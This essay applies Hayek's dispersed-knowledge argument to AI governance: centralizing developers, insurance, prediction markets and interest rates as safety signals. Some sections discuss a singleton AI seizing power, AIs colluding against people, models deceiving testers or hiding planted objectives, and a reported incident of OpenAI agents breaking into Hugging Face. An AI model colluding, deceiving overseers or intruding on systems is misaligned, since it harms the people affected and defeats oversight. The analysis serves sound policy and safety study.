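The main loss from a merger would be independent attempts. Say that each developer has its own method for keeping a very capable model honest, and that each method has a 30 per cent chance of working, whatever happens to the others. The chance that at least one of five works is

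1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent.

A project that backs one method has a 30 per cent chance of success. If the five developers have only two distinct methods between them because they read the same papers and hire each other's staff, the chance that at least one method works is 51 per cent.

A single project could fund five teams and do just as well. CERN has a similar arrangement, in which separate teams built two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, to different designs on the same collider. In 2012 each team found the Higgs boson in its own data. But a single project's leaders have to keep choosing to fund the duplication, and a director who is short of computers may cut four of the five teams. Forethought makes a similar point about checks on a single project's power, which it says would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival".

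The same arithmetic applies to disasters, so more attempts are an advantage only while the world can survive the failures. If each of five developers independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

A sole project would also have nobody to compare itself with. If three developers' models deceive their testers in one, two and nine trials out of a thousand, the developer with nine knows it could do better. Working alone, it might think nine was the best anyone could manage. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that argues for keeping many AI developers and systems, adds that a single organization will usually spend less effort attacking its own models than a whole industry would, so the organization is easier to deceive. A safety researcher whom OpenAI dismisses for dissenting can apply to Anthropic or Google,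 but one dismissed by the only project would have nowhere else to work on the most capable models.

Some effects of a merger are hard to predict. Pooling America's computers might lengthen its lead over China and give it more time to slow down later, or it might prompt China to pool its own. A single project would have fewer systems to guard but would be a more attractive target for thieves. Forethought concludes that centralizing is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. The conclusion also depends on the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI being below 10 per cent, which many people in the field reject. Someone who thinks that chance is 50 per cent, and that a single project would cut it to 35 per cent, could accept all of Forethought's other points and still want the merger.

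Some people expect rising training costs to lead to a merger anyway, but Forethought argues that a second developer can enter as long as market revenue is more than twice the cost of training. If training costs $200 billion and the market is worth $500 billion, a monopolist makes $300 billion, and two developers who split the market still make $50 billion each. In a $350 billion market, each would lose $25 billion. This assumes that the two don't undercut each other's prices. They probably would, so there may be room for fewer developers than the rule implies.

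### An international version

Forethought's 2026 proposal is modelled instead on Intelsat, the consortium through which governments built the first global satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

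Forethought tentatively prefers this to a project run by the United States alone and to regulated private companies. It expects a coalition to restrain whichever member is ahead, which partly answers the 2024 objection about power. It lists reduced innovation and more bureaucracy among the disadvantages.

The project would contract its development out to one or more companies. Anthropic and Google might both work for it, which would keep some variety in methods. But members would have to ban frontier training outside the project, and if the project turned down a company's idea, the company could not pursue it with its own money.

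No such ban protected the real Intelsat from competition. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that Intelsat had to compete with domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and that governments privatized it in 2001. Governments could see from this competition when the consortium had outlived its purpose, but under the AGI treaty they would have no competitors to give them that evidence.

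### One planner or a handful

The frontier developers are themselves planners, so none of this compares central planning with a market of thousands of firms. Coase's point that bargaining over every task is expensive applies especially to research. A contract between a research team and the owner of the computers would have to cover what happens if the experiment fails on the third day or produces a result that deserves ten times the computing, so it is easier to put the team and the computers under the same management.

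Coase argued that firms stop growing partly because managers make more mistakes as they take on more. Competition helps to show when this has happened, because a company that has outgrown its managers loses business to smaller ones. If a government merges every AI developer into one project, it loses that signal and may not find out that the project is too big to manage.

The choice is therefore between one planner and perhaps five. How much that matters depends on the kind of knowledge involved. When the knowledge comes from trying out methods, the first few rivals matter most. In the earlier example, a second attempt raised the chance of success from 30 to 51 per cent, while a fifth raised it only from 76 to 83. A handful of developers can thus provide most of the benefit of having many, and merging them into one would lose most of that benefit.

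No frontier developer has the local knowledge of users, whether there are five developers or one. A nurse knows which mistakes are dangerous on her ward, and that knowledge gets used if the hospital can adapt a model or change supplier. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would allow users' knowledge to be used even under a monopoly, but it would not replace the lost rivalry in training.

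Governments can also supervise a few planners without merging them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Trump administration told the largest frontier developers it would review their new models for the risk that someone could use them to make biological weapons.

### A single controlling AI

An AI project whose systems each help to build a better one may get so far ahead that nobody can restrain it. The project, or the system it has built, could then become a singleton. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, apply Hayek's 1945 paper to this case. They point out that a great deal of local knowledge never reaches the internet, so it never enters the training data. For example, neighbours may keep telling each other that their street needs a coffee shop without a highly intelligent corporation noticing. To gather all such knowledge,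 a controlling AI would need "a camera on every corner", a microphone on every person and possibly a probe in every brain.

"Dispersed Knowledge, the Socialist Calculation Debate and the Case for Decentralized AI Safety" concedes in a footnote that a system could take over the world without being able to run it well, just as many governments mismanage the territory they rule. Ignorance would make the AI's rule wasteful, but it would not stop the AI from seizing power. Hayek's argument therefore gives people a reason to avoid a singleton but does not show that they will avoid one.

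In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that the civilization a singleton would replace is already a superintelligence, in the sense that it solves problems far beyond any individual. They borrow a 1988 thought experiment in which someone passes problems and rewards through the window of a sealed box. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A box with a person in it can solve many more problems, and one with an industrial civilization in it, including algae, fish and Bell Labs, can solve vastly more.

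Civilization combines dispersed knowledge through requests. A baker asks a miller for flour, the miller asks a haulier for a lorry, and the haulier's software gets a route from another program. Nobody has to know every trade involved. Because anyone can refuse a request, the ones that go ahead usually benefit both sides. Civilization has no overall goal, but it tends, imperfectly, towards changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off.

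An AI in charge of the world would need a goal, and its designers would have to work out what people want, or ought to want, before the technology arrived. Philosophers have disagreed about that for thousands of years. Peterson and colleagues conclude that no goal anyone could design would clearly serve people better than the existing process does. This is close to Hayek's point that a free society has no single scale of values.

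The three later developed the case in *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit. One chapter, *Welcome New Players*, uses Hayek's phrase "fatal conceit" for the belief that an intelligent system we design in detail can work better than a framework of rules. Its example of a good framework is seL4, the small core of a computer operating system. The core contains none of the knowledge its programs need. It enforces a few rules about what each program may access, and the programs get whatever else they need from one another.

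This argument overlooks that an AI with a single goal does not have to plan everything centrally. A supermarket chain exists to make a profit, yet it lets the manager in Leeds decide how much ice cream to order in a heatwave. A controlling AI could leave people their property and markets, or split itself into many specialists that see different facts, though Mises would doubt that specialists with one owner could form genuine prices. The knowledge argument is strong against an AI that makes every decision itself, but much weaker against one that holds final power and delegates.

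Peterson and colleagues also argue that anyone able to give the first superintelligent AI a safe goal could instead prevent it from taking over and release many AIs that serve different people. That does not quite follow, because a company might know how to make its own model safe but have no way to make fifty other owners keep theirs safe.

### If the AIs side with one another

The Foresight writers want many AIs with different goals, each too small to dominate and each with a reason to restrain the others. Their model is the US Constitution. Its designers set institutions against each other to prevent tyranny, rather than trying to build a government with the right goals, and accepted that the government would be slower as a result.

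Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who expects superhuman AI to be fatal by default, thinks a balance among AIs would not protect people. Very capable AIs might read each other's code, estimate what each could win in a fight, and agree on a division that gives each at least that much. They would then respect one another's interests, as the Foresight writers hope, but treat people the way a single unchecked government would.

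The Foresight Institute chapter concedes part of this. It cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that programs able to inspect each other's source code might cooperate where we would normally expect them not to, and it warns of AIs "out-cooperating humans". This is a problem for the constitutional model, because checks and balances work partly by making collusion difficult. A president and a judge who strike a corrupt bargain can't be sure the other will keep it, and a clerk may leak it. Two AIs that could prove to each other what they were going to do would have less reason to fear betrayal. Such proof may be hard to give, though, because today's models keep whatever goals they have in billions of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably, and an AI could display one program while running another. These obstacles might delay such bargains, but nobody knows for how long.

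The chapter suggests that people could still be worth dealing with because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a living. If an AI that costs $1 an hour to run can write 100 reports an hour, a person who writes one an hour can earn no more than a cent for each.

Peterson and colleagues accept that civilization serves people only while they have skill or capital to offer, and that AGI may make people's skills worthless. They would therefore give everyone capital through an equal, one-time distribution of tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. The plan would work only if the AIs respected those rights, and they would have no reason to if Yudkowsky's argument is right.

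Drexler, whose work the Foresight writers draw on, has suggested making collusion harder. A user could put a question to several competing AIs, then have other AIs, with different tasks and no memory of earlier questions, criticize the answers. One critic that refused to collude could expose the rest. This is more promising than hoping for a natural balance, but it costs more than asking one model, and critics that are all copies of the same model may share its blind spots or its aims.

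### Ignorance, power and first strikes

Drago, Laine and the Foresight writers also fear concentrated power. Their objection is separate from Hayek's knowledge argument. A dictator who knew every fact about the economy could still rob and imprison people, and a well-meaning planner who knew very little would keep sending goods to the wrong places without being a tyrant.

Helping with one problem can make the other worse. More data would help a benevolent planner, but the cameras that recorded demand for coffee shops would also help a dictator find dissidents. Drago and Laine make this connection when they warn that the surveillance a central system needs would invite a dictatorship. Conversely, courts and elections may restrain a ruler without helping him decide where to send lorries.

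Forethought argues against a single Western AI project almost entirely because it could concentrate power. It worries that a project without competitors would keep its best systems to itself, and that insiders could secretly train those systems to be loyal to a small group. Dispersed knowledge matters to this argument only because rival developers employ the people most likely to notice such training.

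Fear of concentrated power can also lead people to want a government takeover. Gibbons compares the heads of frontier companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because their decisions could also harm millions. Ackerman wants to nationalize the companies to get AI out of the hands of "oligarchs". Hayek's argument is about what decision-makers know, not what they would do with their power, so it cannot settle whether a president or five chief executives would be more dangerous.

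The Foresight Institute chapter also warns that if one country seems about to gain control of the world through AI, others have a reason to attack it while they still can. A government that thinks a war would be half as bad for it as the takeover should prefer war once it considers the takeover more likely than not, provided that an attack would prevent it. The chapter points out that this holds even if AGI is impossible, as long as governments believe in it. The planner's knowledge and good intentions would not deter an attack unless its rivals trusted them.

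A merged American project could set off this kind of fear, and Forethought mentions that China might respond by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from. The international proposal is meant to reduce the danger by rewarding countries that stay outside the project if they stop training frontier models. They would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share in 10 per cent of its equity, and a promise that its members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. China would have to take that promise largely on trust, because the security that protects the models from theft would also keep Chinese inspectors out.

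## Coordinating safety work without prices

People working on AI safety have to coordinate their work, however many groups build AI. In Hayek's example, a canner could help save tin because its price had gone up. Nobody buys or sells a lower chance of catastrophe, so a safety researcher has no such price to watch. This is a serious objection to applying Hayek's argument to AI safety, because he wrote that leaving decisions to the person on the spot "answers only part of our problem" and relied on prices for the rest.

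### Three jobs of a price

Prices do three jobs in Hayek's account. They summarize how scarce a thing is, so the canner doesn't need to hear about the failed mine. They also reward people who respond. The canner who switches to thinner plate keeps the money he saves, so he doesn't need public spirit to switch. Finally, prices end plans that don't work, a point that is clearer in Hayek's 1968 lecture than in the 1945 paper. A canner who keeps using thick plate earns less than his rivals, and if he makes enough such mistakes he has to close.

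AI safety has some prices. Funders pay the going rate for researchers and computers, and customers pay for some kinds of safety. If a hospital will pay more for a model that makes fewer dosing errors, developers learn from their sales that customers care about those errors. Work meant to prevent rare catastrophes lacks this signal from customers.

Suppose too few people know how to test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. A shortage of tin would raise its price for canners everywhere within days. A shortage of these testers might raise their salaries, which may draw some biologists into the field. But salaries reflect what employers want, and an employer may prefer a test that will satisfy journalists to one that will find the danger. If no employer wants a particular test, salaries won't rise for the people who can run it, however useful the test would be.

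Rewards are also only loosely tied to results. A researcher who finds a cheap way to halve the chance of a disaster helps billions of people who will never pay her. She may get a better job, but a colleague may get one too for a demonstration that looked more impressive but had no effect.

Financial losses also do not reliably close failed safety programmes. A bakery without customers closes within months, but a safety programme that reduces no risk can run for ten years if its donors like its reports. A good programme can close because its donor has lost interest. Grants do end, so there is some selection, but it favours whatever funders believe in.

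### Mises against both sides

Mises argued that under public ownership production goods have no market, so planners have no prices for comparing costs. AI safety lacks a market for a different reason. A lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone whether or not they pay, so it is hard to sell. The rest of his argument does not depend on public ownership, so it applies to a hundred private donors as much as to a ministry.

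Suppose one donor pays $3 million for a security project that lowers the chance of a disaster by one in 100,000, while another turns down a testing project that would have done the same for $500,000. If risk reduction had a market price, as tin does, the testers would have offered theirs for less, and the first donor could have bought six times as much for the same money. But neither donor can measure the reduction. Their guesses might differ by a factor of a hundred, and there is no trading to bring them closer. A single foundation would at least apply the same guess to both projects, though that guess might be bad.

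Mises thought people could weigh a waterfall or their honour without prices, because they value such things for their own sake. He thought this direct judgment fails for goods used to make other things, such as the iron in rails and machines. A tool for reading a model's inner workings is also valuable for what other people can later do with it, so direct judgment doesn't help much in valuing it.

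Lange's trial-and-error method doesn't help either. His planning board could correct a wrong price because it saw stocks of a good pile up or run down, and safety has no stocks to observe. A government could offer $1 billion for every reduction of one in a thousand in the yearly risk of catastrophe, but nobody could certify the reduction.

So the calculation argument gives no reason to prefer many funders to one, though the knowledge argument still does, because researchers know things that a central office doesn't. But people who favour decentralized safety work need another explanation of how separate decisions add up to a sensible whole, and markets that do price danger are the obvious place to look.

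### What insurers will cover

An insurance premium comes closest to a price for safety. If a developer buys $500 million of cover and the insurer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay all of it, the annual premium has to be at least $5 million. If a new safeguard halves that chance, a competing insurer can charge $2.5 million less, and the developer will adopt the safeguard if it costs less than that. The premium summarizes the danger, and an insurer who misjudges the danger or the value of the safeguard loses money.

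Insurers have successfully promoted safety in other fields. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and towns and states still turn its model codes into law. Car insurers have paid for crash tests for decades.

Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI-related damage. CSIS cites a report from April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. Over 60 insurers filed for these exclusions this year. One of them, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could cancel the cover. Not every insurer will use the permission it has obtained, and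 AIG has said it has no current plans to. But in October 2025 the Geneva Association, the industry's research body, published a table showing how eight types of corporate policy treat 14 AI risks, and 90 of the 112 combinations were exclusions. Businesses could still insure against, for example, injuries from a defective product or a privacy breach.

Insurers have two good reasons for caution. First, they can't see which models a customer runs or how carefully its staff check the results, so they can't charge careless customers more. Second, a defect in a widely used model could harm ten thousand of an insurer's customers in the same week, whereas a warehouse fire rarely affects more than a few.

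The cover that developers can get is small compared with what might go wrong. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for new AI risks. The insurer AIUC puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. If such a catastrophe had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected damage would be $100 million a year, but an insurer with a $300 million limit would expect to pay only $300,000. A safeguard that halved the chance would save the public $50 million a year and take $150,000 off the premium. (Even this assumes that a court would hold the developer liable, since a liability policy pays only what the developer owes.)

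Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity. In the extreme case of human extinction, the premium would not reflect the risk at all. An insurer could sell cover for a penny because nobody would be left to claim.

Insurance can work better for frequent, modest harms. Munich Re agrees a target error rate with a customer and pays if the model exceeds it. Air Canada lost only 812 Canadian dollars over a false statement by its chatbot, and with enough cases of that size an insurer can work out which chatbots are reliable. A hospital comparing two AI suppliers might learn a good deal from the cost of insuring each.

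The insurers' retreat, which CSIS calls regulating "by withdrawal", is a crude signal. An exclusion applies equally to a hospital that checks every AI answer and one that checks none, so neither learns what to fix. The broker Gallagher Re has said that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers restrict access to some of their most capable models.

Better AI insurance may come, as cover for cyberattacks did after insurers had at first excluded them. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS discusses, concluded that cyber insurance mostly failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed on price, checked little, and paid so many ransoms that they may have helped to finance the criminals. CSIS replies that those insurers had no shared records of incidents and no way to see inside their customers' systems, and that AI insurers could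 have both from the start. That seems right, but most of the information would then come from inspectors and reports, and the premium would only pass it on.

### Inspectors from the plant next door

American nuclear operators have run a system of this sort for over forty years. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and the following year a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes some people on loan from other companies' plants. The team watches the staff at work and grades the plant. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums.

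A visiting operator who sees a crew rush through a checklist can tell whether the rushing matters, because she does the same job at her own site. Much of what she notices would never appear in a report to a regulator. Her tacit knowledge informs the grade, which an insurer can then use to set the premium.

She also has a reason to be honest. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the nuclear industry *Hostages of Each Other* because one more serious accident anywhere could have led the public to demand that every plant close. When regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty, INPO's criticism of the company helped push out its senior managers. The contempt of other nuclear executives probably had more influence than the premium.

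Frontier developers could copy the inspections more easily than the insurance. NEIL covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of being shut down, while other arrangements cover harm to the public. Its premiums still partly reflect public danger, because a reactor accident that hurts people nearby will usually wreck the reactor too. Premiums for similar insurance on data centres would not reflect the danger of a model helping someone build a virus, because the data centre would be undamaged. Five developers also could not spread a large loss among themselves as dozens of utilities could.

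CSIS adds that nuclear comparisons are limited because inspectors could always find the hundred or so American reactors, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of their own processes. This matters less for faults that arise in training, which takes place at a few companies. Rivalry is harder to get around, because AI developers compete for the same customers, while most utilities of the 1980s had their own territories and lost little by showing a neighbour how they ran a control room. Anthropic withheld part of METR's findings so that other developers would not see them. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models in 2025 and published what they found, so rivalry doesn't rule out inspection altogether.

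### Bets on survival

Prediction markets don't need inspectors. People trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so if a contract sells for 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at roughly 30 per cent. Anyone who knows better can make money by trading, which moves the price. People who keep guessing wrong lose their stakes.

Prediction markets can be used to judge research. Anna Dreber and colleagues set one up for *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research* (2015), in which psychologists bet on whether other teams would be able to repeat published experiments. The market prices correctly predicted the result for 71 per cent of 41 studies, compared with 58 per cent for a survey of the same people taken beforehand. A safety funder could run a market on whether a method for detecting lies will still work on next year's models. The price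 might reveal doubts about a colleague's work that researchers would rather not put in writing. But traders need bets that settle reasonably soon, and few would tie up their savings for twenty years to bet on which method will prevent a disaster.

Extinction is a worse case, because the winner can't collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2040 is worth nothing to anybody. Somebody who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction should be willing to pay almost a dollar, apart from interest, for a contract that pays $1 if humanity survives, rather than 80 cents, because she would have no use for the money if she lost it. An optimist would pay about the same, so nobody can tell from the price what either believes.

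Share prices have the same defect. Before Anthropic's shares were listed, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock warning to investors that the company's products might cause civilization to collapse. An investor who believed this couldn't protect herself by buying shares in a supermarket chain, because the collapse would make those worthless too. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2026) makes the general point that if two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect if money still matters on that date, and not on the chance that it won't.

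The way to bet on the end of the world is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still living on the Earth's surface at the start of 2030. This bet is a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, and people make loans all the time without thinking about extinction. Ordinary interest rates may therefore already contain the information that a prediction market can't supply.

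### Danger and growth in the interest rate

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that they should. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save. People who expect to be much richer soon don't have much reason either, since an extra dollar will mean less to them then. In both cases savings fall, and borrowers have to offer more interest to get them. With the chance of extinction written out separately, the formula is roughly

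r = ρ + x + θg.

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption. The curvature term θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Suppose impatience is 1 per cent and θ is 1.

| | Impatience | Extinction risk | Growth × curvature | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
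| 3 points more risk | 1% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| 3 points more growth | 1% | 0% | 5% | 6% |

In the second row there is a 46 per cent chance that everyone will be dead within twenty years (1 − 0.97²⁰). In the third, people will by then be consuming about 2.7 times as much as they do today. A lender who sees only the 6 per cent interest rate can't tell which of these futures other people expect.

No one knows θ exactly, either. Economists usually put it between 0.5 and 5. If it were 2, three percentage points of growth would raise the rate as much as six percentage points of extinction risk.

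None of this refutes Chow and colleagues, who wanted to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Either kind of rise in real interest rates would serve that purpose. In the January 2023 forum post where their argument first appeared, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that the 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at only 1.6 per cent, so either traders didn't expect such AI for decades or they were badly mistaken. They admitted that there was almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates. The best evidence was indirect, such as a finding that people in Malawi saved more once a new AIDS treatment let them expect longer lives.

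People who expect to survive a disaster, but to be poorer afterward, will save more now, which pushes the interest rate down. If AI made both extinction and a disaster that most people survive more likely, this effect could cancel out the rise caused by extinction risk, and the rate might not move.

Even a large danger could be hard to detect among ordinary movements in real interest rates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Spread evenly, 10 per cent over ten years is about one percentage point a year. The forum post's figures show the American 10-year real rate rising by more than two and a half points between March and December 2022, as central banks fought inflation.

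Andrews and Farboodi tried to get around this by looking only at the periods around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. So investors seem to react to AI progress, but yields fell where the simple formula predicts that either faster growth or greater danger would raise them.

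With θ at 2, a simple version of their model offers two explanations for the average fall. Investors may have lowered their estimate of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. "Extreme" covers extinction and a world so rich that nobody needs to save, so the second explanation could mean relief or disappointment. Other explanations don't require investors to be gloomier about growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca, in whose model growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. This can happen if the gains from AI go to people who own risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to have less.

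Even if economists settled all this and could read the danger from the bond market every day, a donor would still not know whether to fund virus testing or better locks on data centres, because the interest rate reflects the total danger and not what would reduce it. The rate would help the donor decide when to spend. Chow and colleagues suggest that a donor who thinks rates are too low should borrow now and spend the money on safety. At a real rate of 2 per cent, a donor who borrowed $1 million today would owe $1.8 million in thirty years if humanity survived.

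A researcher might even be able to profit from making the world safer. If her discovery cut the yearly risk of extinction by one percentage point, and the real interest rate fell from 6 to 5 per cent, a bond paying a fixed real sum in thirty years would rise in price by a third. She could buy such bonds the day before publishing. But she would profit only if traders understood at once how her discovery affected the risk, and if they could judge safety research that well, funders could ask them for their assessments directly.

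### Learning from what others do

People also coordinate by watching one another. Emily Chamlee-Wright and Justus Myers argued in *Discovery and Social Learning in Non-Priced Environments* (2008) that the kind of learning Hayek described can take place without money prices, because social networks carry other signals. Chamlee-Wright spent years studying New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where a family deciding whether to rebuild needed to know whether the neighbourhood would recover, which depended on what hundreds of other families decided. No price settled that question, but the family could learn something from seeing that the church had reopened or that a neighbour had started on her roof. If they knew the neighbour was cautious, they could give her decision extra weight.

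Without prices, people working on AI safety can still take signals from what others do. Researchers notice which problems their most careful colleagues have started working on. Developers also copy one another. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy on what it would do as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, though no law required any of them to do so.

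The neighbour's return helps the neighbourhood recover a little, so it is part of what the family wanted to know about. But a third developer's adoption of a safety policy shows us that the developer finds it useful or thinks people expect it, and the policy may still fail to prevent a disaster.

Imitation can also spread a mistake. Suppose that laboratories choose in turn between two safety methods, one of which works. Each has its own private evidence, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and can see what the earlier ones chose. If the first two choose the same method, the third should follow them even if its own evidence points the other way, since two hints outweigh one. So should everybody after it. The first two are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09, and if they disagree the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the whole field ends up on the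 wrong method is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 16 per cent.

If forty laboratories had instead pooled their evidence and voted, they would almost never have been wrong. In a market, someone who thinks the crowd is mistaken can buy what it is neglecting and profit if she is right, but a junior researcher who works on what her field is neglecting may find it harder to get her next grant.

Families in New Orleans would have discovered a mistake quickly enough, because they could see when a street stayed empty. Until a catastrophe comes close, a researcher's reputation for preventing one can't be checked against events in this way. It depends on whether her arguments convince her colleagues, who may all have read the same papers.

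### Relief after a flood and walls before it

Katrina is also the main example in *The Use of Knowledge in Natural-Disaster Relief Management* (2007), in which Russell Sobel and Peter Leeson applied Hayek's argument to government relief. They said relief workers have to find out whether a disaster has happened, what people need and who has it, and whether the help is working. A distant agency is slow at all three. After Katrina, the federal emergency agency bought far more ice than it could hand out, and some of the ice trucks ended up in Maine. In Waveland, Mississippi, a Wal-Mart manager bulldozed a path into her wrecked store and gave the neighbours whatever was still usable.

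Wal-Mart had its stock and lorries because it sells things for profit the rest of the year, so the comparison doesn't fully separate coordination with prices from coordination without them. But the manager didn't need a price to see that people standing in the car park had no dry clothes.

In an AI emergency, even the first of Sobel and Leeson's questions may be hard to answer. CSIS recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, five days passed between Hugging Face announcing an intrusion and OpenAI acknowledging that its own model was responsible. Hugging Face could see the break-in and OpenAI could find out what its model had been doing, but the public had to wait for someone to connect the two. Once companies know what has happened, separate responses should work fairly well, because each company can patch its own systems and copy whatever worked for the last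 victim.

New Orleans flooded largely because its floodwalls gave way, and the Army Corps of Engineers, which had designed them, later admitted to errors in the design. That was a failure of central direction, but the neighbours who judged so well when to rebuild a street had not spotted the errors either. Watching each other would not have helped, because the walls looked sound until the water rose. Much of the work on AI catastrophes also involves preventing failures that are hard to see in advance, so the successes of decentralized relief are weak evidence that decentralized prevention will succeed.

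Safety researchers have begun to test their methods on models with deliberately planted flaws. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the aim was. Three teams found it. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. Exercises like this let investigators earn a reputation for being right without waiting for a disaster, and they show other teams which methods and kinds of access are useful. They are a better guide than imitation alone, though an aim that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that a model acquired by accident.

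## Harms that developers do not pay for

A developer that finds a hidden aim in its own model knows at least as much about the danger as any outsider, but it still has to decide whether to release the model. Local knowledge protects nobody if the person who has it gains by ignoring it. A developer may well gain, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

Suppose that releasing a model a few months early would earn its developer $1 billion and add a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident that causes $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

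0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion,

or ten times the profit. If the courts can make the developer pay only 1 per cent of the damage, though, its expected bill is $100 million. It releases the model and expects to come out $900 million ahead.

Better knowledge would not change the developer's decision. If the safety team worked for another month and found that the chance was really 0.5 per cent, the expected damage would rise to $50 billion, but the developer's expected bill would rise only to $500 million. The developer would hold back only if the chance were above 1 per cent, at which point everyone else would face an expected loss of about $100 billion. Hayek's canner responds to the price of tin because he pays all of it, whereas this developer would pay only a hundredth of the damage it caused.

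Real companies are less indifferent than this. Their executives have consciences and families, and a scandal drives customers away. Developers also aren't paid for all the good they do. If the early release were worth $12 billion more to customers than they paid for it, it would justify the risk, and a rule based only on the damage would wrongly stop it. But the developer's profit is a poor guide to whether a release is worth the risk.

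Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that companies keep the gains from frontier development but do not account for the harm of catastrophic risk when they decide what to release. They add that the possibility of a catastrophe does harm even if the catastrophe never happens, because people live in fear of it and spend money on precautions.

### Hayek on smoke

Hayek accepted that prices fail in such cases. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he wrote that competition works well only if an owner benefits from every useful service his property provides and suffers for all the damage it does to others. The law can't always arrange this. His examples of damage that an owner does not pay for were deforestation, some methods of farming, and factory smoke and noise. In these cases, he wrote, "we must find some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism".

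But he argued that the need to regulate smoke doesn't prove that the government should suppress competition where competition works. Smoke from a furniture factory, for example, doesn't justify planning the production of chairs. By the same reasoning, the danger of a careless release can justify public control over releases, but it doesn't justify having one authority decide which safety experiments to run or which model a hospital should buy.

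Hayek accepted bans on poisonous substances, and later on phosphorus matches, provided that the rule applied equally to all producers and was not a disguised way to control prices and quantities. A law against releasing any model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would meet both conditions. A law that set how many customers each developer could serve probably would not, because Hayek thought that fixing quantities stops prices from reflecting changes in people's circumstances. That objection is weaker for harms that prices never reflected.

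The concession leaves a gap in Hayek's argument, because he did not explain how an official who regulates smoke would learn the factory's costs. The official knows no more about them than Lange's planning board did.

### A race with precautions

Competition can also weaken a developer's reasons to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

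A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

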